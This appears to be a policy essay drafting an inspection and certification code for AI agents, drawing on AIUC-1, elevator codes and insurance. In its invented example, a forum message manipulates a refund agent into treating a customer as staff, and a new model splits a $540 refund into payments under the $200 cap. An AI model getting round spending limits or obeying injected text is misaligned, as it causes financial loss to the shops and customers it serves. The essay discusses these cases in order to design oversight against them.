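The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched a set of rules called AIUC-1 in 2025. It has 51 requirements, according to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, covering security, reliability, privacy and other areas. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists one that limits the data an agent can reach. Under that limit, a refund agent would see the order in dispute but not the customer's whole history.

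An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps close them. It then attacks the working agent with simulated threats, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

Established organizations have begun working with AIUC. BSI offers the part of the audit that covers a company's policies and processes (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation as an assessor in November. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American accountants' professional body has partnered with AIUC on a certification of its own.

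The main weakness is that AIUC has too many roles. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. Zeltser compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the credit rating agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since their insurance business would bear the losses on a bad agent. That is a real incentive, but it applies only to losses up to the policy limit.

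AIUC also helps a company fix its safeguards and then tests them. Colorado forbids elevator inspectors from judging an installation they consulted on. A public code could borrow AIUC-1's tests and quarterly schedule, but it should assign advising and testing to different organizations.

### One model in ten thousand shops

A flaw in an AI model can appear on the same day in every business that uses the model, whereas a broken elevator door lock endangers people in one building.

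Suppose 10,000 shops each run a refund agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 100 agents will fail each year, and the number will be between 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of years. If every failure comes from the same flaw in a shared model, the average is still 100 a year, but no agents fail in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 fail in the remaining year. An inspector checking each shop's record would find no failures before that year.

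The draft code therefore has two layers. The developer applies for approval of each model version, and the authority tests the version with common kinds of tool and attaches conditions. The business that runs an agent then needs a certificate for its own deployment, which covers the model together with the instructions, tools and limits. The duties divide as follows:

| | Developer | Shop |
|---|---|---|
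| Before use | Gets the model approved and discloses known weaknesses | Gets the whole agent inspected |
| Updates | Numbers every version and announces changes in advance | Tests its agent before switching |
| Faults | Warns every affected business within 24 hours | Reports incidents to the authority and the developer |
| Stopping | Can withdraw a version | Can cut off the agent's tools |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* already recommend something similar. Each company's independent assessment covers the components and data that company is responsible for, and a customer reads its provider's audit report for gaps that affect its own use.

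Many shops will buy a finished agent from a vendor rather than directly from the developer. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* lists an AIUC-1 certificate for one such vendor's customer-service agents. The draft would let a vendor have its standard product inspected once. The shop's own inspection would then cover only what the shop added, such as its refund policy and its connection to the payment system.

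This shortcut matters because inspecting every shop in full would require many inspectors. If each full inspection took two working days, 10,000 shops would need about 90 full-time inspectors, and a million shops would need about 9,000.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can run a copy. This makes inspection easier in one respect, because the inspector can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the approved version's hash. With a rented model, the inspector has to trust the developer's version number.

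If the developer never applies for approval, the shop or the company that hosts the model for it could apply instead, and other businesses could then rely on the result. A business that retrains the model, or compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, creates a new version that needs new tests.

The code cannot be used to recall a published model, because the developer cannot withdraw or fix copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by retraining it. A fraudster who runs a copy at home will not apply for a certificate. The authority can enforce the code against businesses, and it could put pressure on reluctant ones through payment companies, which could refuse to connect an uncertified agent.

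That is good enough for wrongful refunds. It would be nearly useless for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because the rule would restrain only people who chose to follow it. Any useful check on such a model has to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

### The draft clauses

In the table, "existing" means a company, regulator or standard already uses nearly the same rule. "Adapted" means the rule comes from another field or needs substantial changes. "New" means the rule has no close precedent in elevator regulation, medical software, driverless cars or AI rules now in force. All the numbers are illustrative.

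| Clause | Draft rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The worst plausible failure decides the treatment. An agent that can do little harm only registers. One that can cause limited, repairable loss needs a certificate. One that could kill people, or cause losses that nobody can cap, needs a license from a separate regulator. | Adapted from the EU's risk classes, which mostly go by type of use |
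| Action limits | Software outside the model limits each refund to $200 and all refunds to $2,000 a day. | Existing |
| Hand-over | Refunds above $200 go to an employee. Customers can ask for an employee at any time. | Existing |
| Stop | One control outside the model cuts off every tool. The tools also shut off if the message filter or the log fails. | Adapted from the elevator brake |
| Logs | The shop records every action, with the version number of the agent, and keeps the records for two years. | Adapted from vehicle software rules |
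| Acceptance test | The agent makes at most four wrongful refunds in 1,000 test requests that the shop has not seen. | New |
| Periodic inspection | The certificate lasts one year. An inspector repeats the tests every quarter and makes at least one unannounced check. | Existing in AIUC-1, except for the unannounced check, which is new |
| Changes | Maintenance needs a log entry. A change within a pre-approved plan needs a test that the shop runs itself. Any other change that could affect what the agent does is an alteration, and the old version stays in service until the new one passes inspection. The shop can switch off a tool or lower a limit at once. | Adapted from elevator alterations and the FDA's change plans |
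| Inspectors | The authority examines and licenses inspectors, assigns them at random and bills the shop. | Adapted from elevator licensing and the pollution audits in Gujarat |
| Public certificate | An online register shows the agent's version, model, tools, limits and expiry date. | Adapted from voluntary registers |
| Incident reports | The shop names the part that failed and reports how many requests the agent handled. | New |
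| Shutdown | The authority can suspend one tool, one deployment or the approval of a model. | Adapted from California's driverless-car permits |
| Systems already in use | The stop and the logs are due within six months. The first inspection is due within twelve, or at the first alteration if that comes sooner. | Adapted from the 1925 elevator code |
| Emergency revision | The committee can change a test method within 30 days. The change lapses after a year unless the full committee confirms it. Only the authority can change the required level of safety. | Adapted from ASME's "cases" |

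The payment limits have the best support. IMDA, the Singapore agency, cites requiring approval for payments above a set amount as an example of human control. Future AGI, a software vendor, gives the example of a refund agent that pays up to $100 by itself, needs a manager's approval for up to $1,000 and sends larger refunds to the finance department. The vendor distinguishes this policy, which software enforces, from the instructions that the model reads. The American brokerage regulator FINRA also recommends human oversight and restrictions on what agents can do, according to Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*.

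An employee who has approved 99 sensible refunds may not look closely at the next one. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight for this reason. An inspector could run such an audit by slipping ten plainly wrong refunds into the approval queue and counting how many the employee rejects.

The acceptance test is designed to show that the agent's rate of wrongful refunds is below 1%. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass, by making four or fewer errors in 1,000 requests, only about 3% of the time. A shorter test that required 299 requests without an error would offer similar confidence, since the same agent would pass just under 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). But the shorter test would fail many more good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.2% would pass it only 55% of the time, compared with about 95% for the longer test. Since a computer can send the requests, the extra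 701 add little work.

Both calculations assume that the test requests resemble those of real customers. Someone trying to cheat the shop will look for a message that works, and a low error rate among honest customers gives no protection once that message is on the internet. The draft would need a separate set of hostile tests, and the daily limit is meant to cover the attacks those tests miss.

A yearly certificate fits the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, which call for an independent audit at least once a year. According to AI CERTs, the testing company UL issues an AI certificate that lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year. Three years seems too long for an agent whose model may be retired after about 14 months.

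Even a year is too long if the facts behind the certificate change. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit list its assumptions and that its findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Under the draft, the certificate would lapse if the agent's version number changed without a matching test or inspection on file. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. The draft should adopt these waiting periods, since the first inspectors will probably come from the companies they inspect.

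Singapore offers a precedent for fast revision. IMDA issued its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it on May 20 after industry feedback, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). But the framework was only guidance, so nobody had to change a working system to comply. A binding code revised at that pace would have to give shops time to adjust.

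### The refund agent's year

Consider an invented kitchenware shop whose agent pays about 40 refunds a day, averaging $30. That comes to $1,200, comfortably under the daily limit.

In January the shop registers the agent and submits a plan for future edits to its refund policy. The developer already has approval for the model, on the condition that any payment tool has a spending limit enforced outside the model. In February an inspector sends 1,000 requests to a copy of the agent that cannot move real money. It makes three wrongful refunds, which is within the number allowed, and passes a $240 request to an employee. The inspector then switches off the message filter, and the agent keeps paying refunds, so it fails the inspection. The shop changes the software so that refunds stop when the filter does, the inspector repeats the test, and the authority issues a certificate on March 1.

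In May the shop shortens its return period from 45 days to 30. The change plan covers this, so the shop runs the test itself, with new requests from the authority's pool. The agent makes nine wrongful refunds because an old help page in its memory still gives 45 days. After the shop deletes the page, the agent makes two in a second test with different requests. The shop files the result and the new version number, and no inspector visits.

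For the unannounced check in July, an inspector buys a kettle as an ordinary customer and complains that it is cracked. The agent pays the correct refund but also promises a free replacement, which the shop does not offer. The shop gets 30 days to fix the problem.

In September the developer announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. Replacing it counts as an alteration, so the old version stays in service while an inspector tests the new one. The new model makes only one wrongful refund in the standard test. But when a customer demands $540 for a damaged set of pans, it pays three refunds of $180, each below the $200 limit. The old model had never done this. The shop adds a refund limit per order, and the new version passes. The inspector reports the split payments to the code committee, which uses its emergency procedure to add them to everyone's tests.

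One Saturday in November, somebody posts a message on a discount forum that makes the model treat a customer as a shop employee. The agent has already paid $800 in refunds that day. It then pays 30 wrongful refunds of $40 each, losing the shop $1,200, before it reaches the $2,000 limit and can pay no more.

The shop reports the incident on Sunday and names the model as the part that failed. Seventy other shops with the same model send similar reports. On Monday the authority suspends the model's approval for payment tools, which affects all 10,000 shops that use it. Their agents keep answering questions about deliveries, while employees handle refunds by hand. At five minutes per refund, this takes the shop's employees a little over three hours a day. If every shop had lost $1,200 before the suspension, the total would have been $12 million, so a limit that protects one shop well can still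 allow large combined losses when thousands of shops use the same model.

The developer has a fix by Thursday. The authority tests it against the forum message and several hundred variations, and restores the approval the following Tuesday. Inspectors cannot visit 10,000 shops that week, so each shop reruns its own tests and files the results, and inspectors recheck 100 shops at random. The kitchenware shop's agent is paying refunds again ten days after the suspension.

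Because the year is invented, it tests only whether the clauses fit together. It shows that the draft would not catch an agent that wrongly refuses refunds. The acceptance test counts only wrongful payments, and the shop has little reason to report refusals that save it money. The code would need a matching limit on wrongful refusals, and inspectors would have to look for them in the logs.

### An agent with wide permissions

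The draft works less well if the shop's owner also wants an assistant that can read email, browse the web and use the company's credit card. IMDA describes agents of this kind, which operate a computer and browser and can therefore take any action that a person could take with them. Several clauses then fail:

- **Action limits** depend on a short list of tools. The card can have a limit, but an email to the wrong person has no natural cap.
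- The **acceptance test** needs requests with known right answers. For "sort out my trip to Denver," there may be dozens of good answers and no agreed way to score them.
- **Hand-over** stops being practical when a large share of the agent's actions could matter. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.
- The **change** rules assume that the shop knows when it has changed something. The owner of a personal assistant might connect a new account every week, and each one would be an alteration.

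The logs, version numbers and shutdown powers would still work, although a shutdown might come after the damage. Robots that keep learning after release cause a related difficulty. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Embodied AI* that such learning challenges existing methods of safety testing.

An owner could get a certificate by limiting the assistant to, for example, a separate email account that cannot send without approval, a list of permitted websites and a prepaid card. Many owners will find such an assistant much less useful. An assistant with full access should not get a certificate, because customers would take even a heavily qualified one as a sign that somebody had checked the assistant properly.

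### Is it too early for a code?

One objection is that a code written now would freeze immature practice. Sharma (2023) argues in *Setting a Higher Bar* that a regulation can require companies to attack their own models in tests but cannot separate good testing from perfunctory testing, because what counts as good testing changes over time. Sharma would prefer to license individual engineers, as states license doctors, arguing that licensing companies or products would strengthen the firms that already dominate the industry.

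Sharma also partly answers the objection by noting that professional standards usually begin as crude rules against the worst practices and become more sophisticated later. The draft's spending limits, logs and stop are crude in this sense, and they should be as useful with next year's model as with this year's. California's elevator orders of 1916 were unfinished too, and the subcommittees learned about weak rope fastenings because they had to write a rule about them. The objection is stronger against the acceptance test, which could be out of date within months, and the emergency procedure helps only if the committee uses it.

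The point about large firms is harder to answer. If an inspection cost $5,000, it would take 5% of the revenue of a shop with $100,000 in annual sales, while a large retailer would hardly notice it. North America's expensive elevators suggest that a code committee can overlook such costs for decades. Under the draft, a small shop could buy an agent that the vendor has already had inspected, or set a daily limit so low that the agent only has to register. The first option favors large vendors and the second restricts the agent, so small shops would still be at some disadvantage.

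### Would insurance be enough?

Another view is that the market will do this job faster. Neely (2026) argues in *AIUC $40m* that an insurer that prices an agent's mistakes disciplines the agent's owner better than any framework document, and concludes that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one."

The courts could add to that pressure without any new law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts can use voluntary standards to decide whether a company was negligent, and that following industry custom is not always a defense. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a shop that did not set a spending limit might be negligent today.

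These are good arguments for refund agents. But a lack of insurance prevents an agent's deployment only if someone requires insurance. Existing policies may not help either. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that conventional insurance was not designed for AI agents and that disputes over coverage may already be forming. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks.

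Shared models are also a problem for insurers, because premiums that cover 100 claims a year will not cover 10,000 in one weekend. Lawsuits fail to address small harms as well as enormous ones, since hardly anyone will sue over a $40 refund. Sharma points out that people who do sue must first suffer the harm, then prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine.

For an agent with a low daily limit, compulsory insurance from audited insurers might achieve most of what the draft does at lower cost. The authority could accept an insurer's test results instead of running its own tests. A few years of claims data would show whether certified agents lose less money than agents that are only insured.

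### Catastrophic risk

Some critics would call all of this far too weak. A deployment certificate applies when a business starts using a model, but the worst dangers can come earlier. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm even if the public never uses it, for instance if someone steals it or the developer relies on it internally. The UK AI Security Institute's agents attacked strangers during a test. On this view, only a regulator that can refuse a license before release, or even before training, is strong enough.

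This is largely right, which is why the draft puts agents that could kill people under a separate regulator. Inspecting shops does nothing about a stolen model. Approving model versions would help a little, but a committee that is good at testing refund agents has no special ability to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A license would still need a standard behind it. The strongest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe are not yet feasible, so a licensing regulator would have to make many decisions on incomplete evidence. It might also avoid looking for bad news. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found serious safety problems had persisted beneath formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

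Kierans and colleagues suggest capping the liability of developers that take part in certification, as the United States does for its nuclear industry, to encourage them to join. They acknowledge that a cap limits what the operator pays but does not reduce the size of the accident. It would also weaken one of the few financial reasons AI developers have to be careful, so the draft does not include one. The draft should, however, require every refund agent's certificate to carry a plain notice that the inspection did not cover catastrophic misuse of the model.
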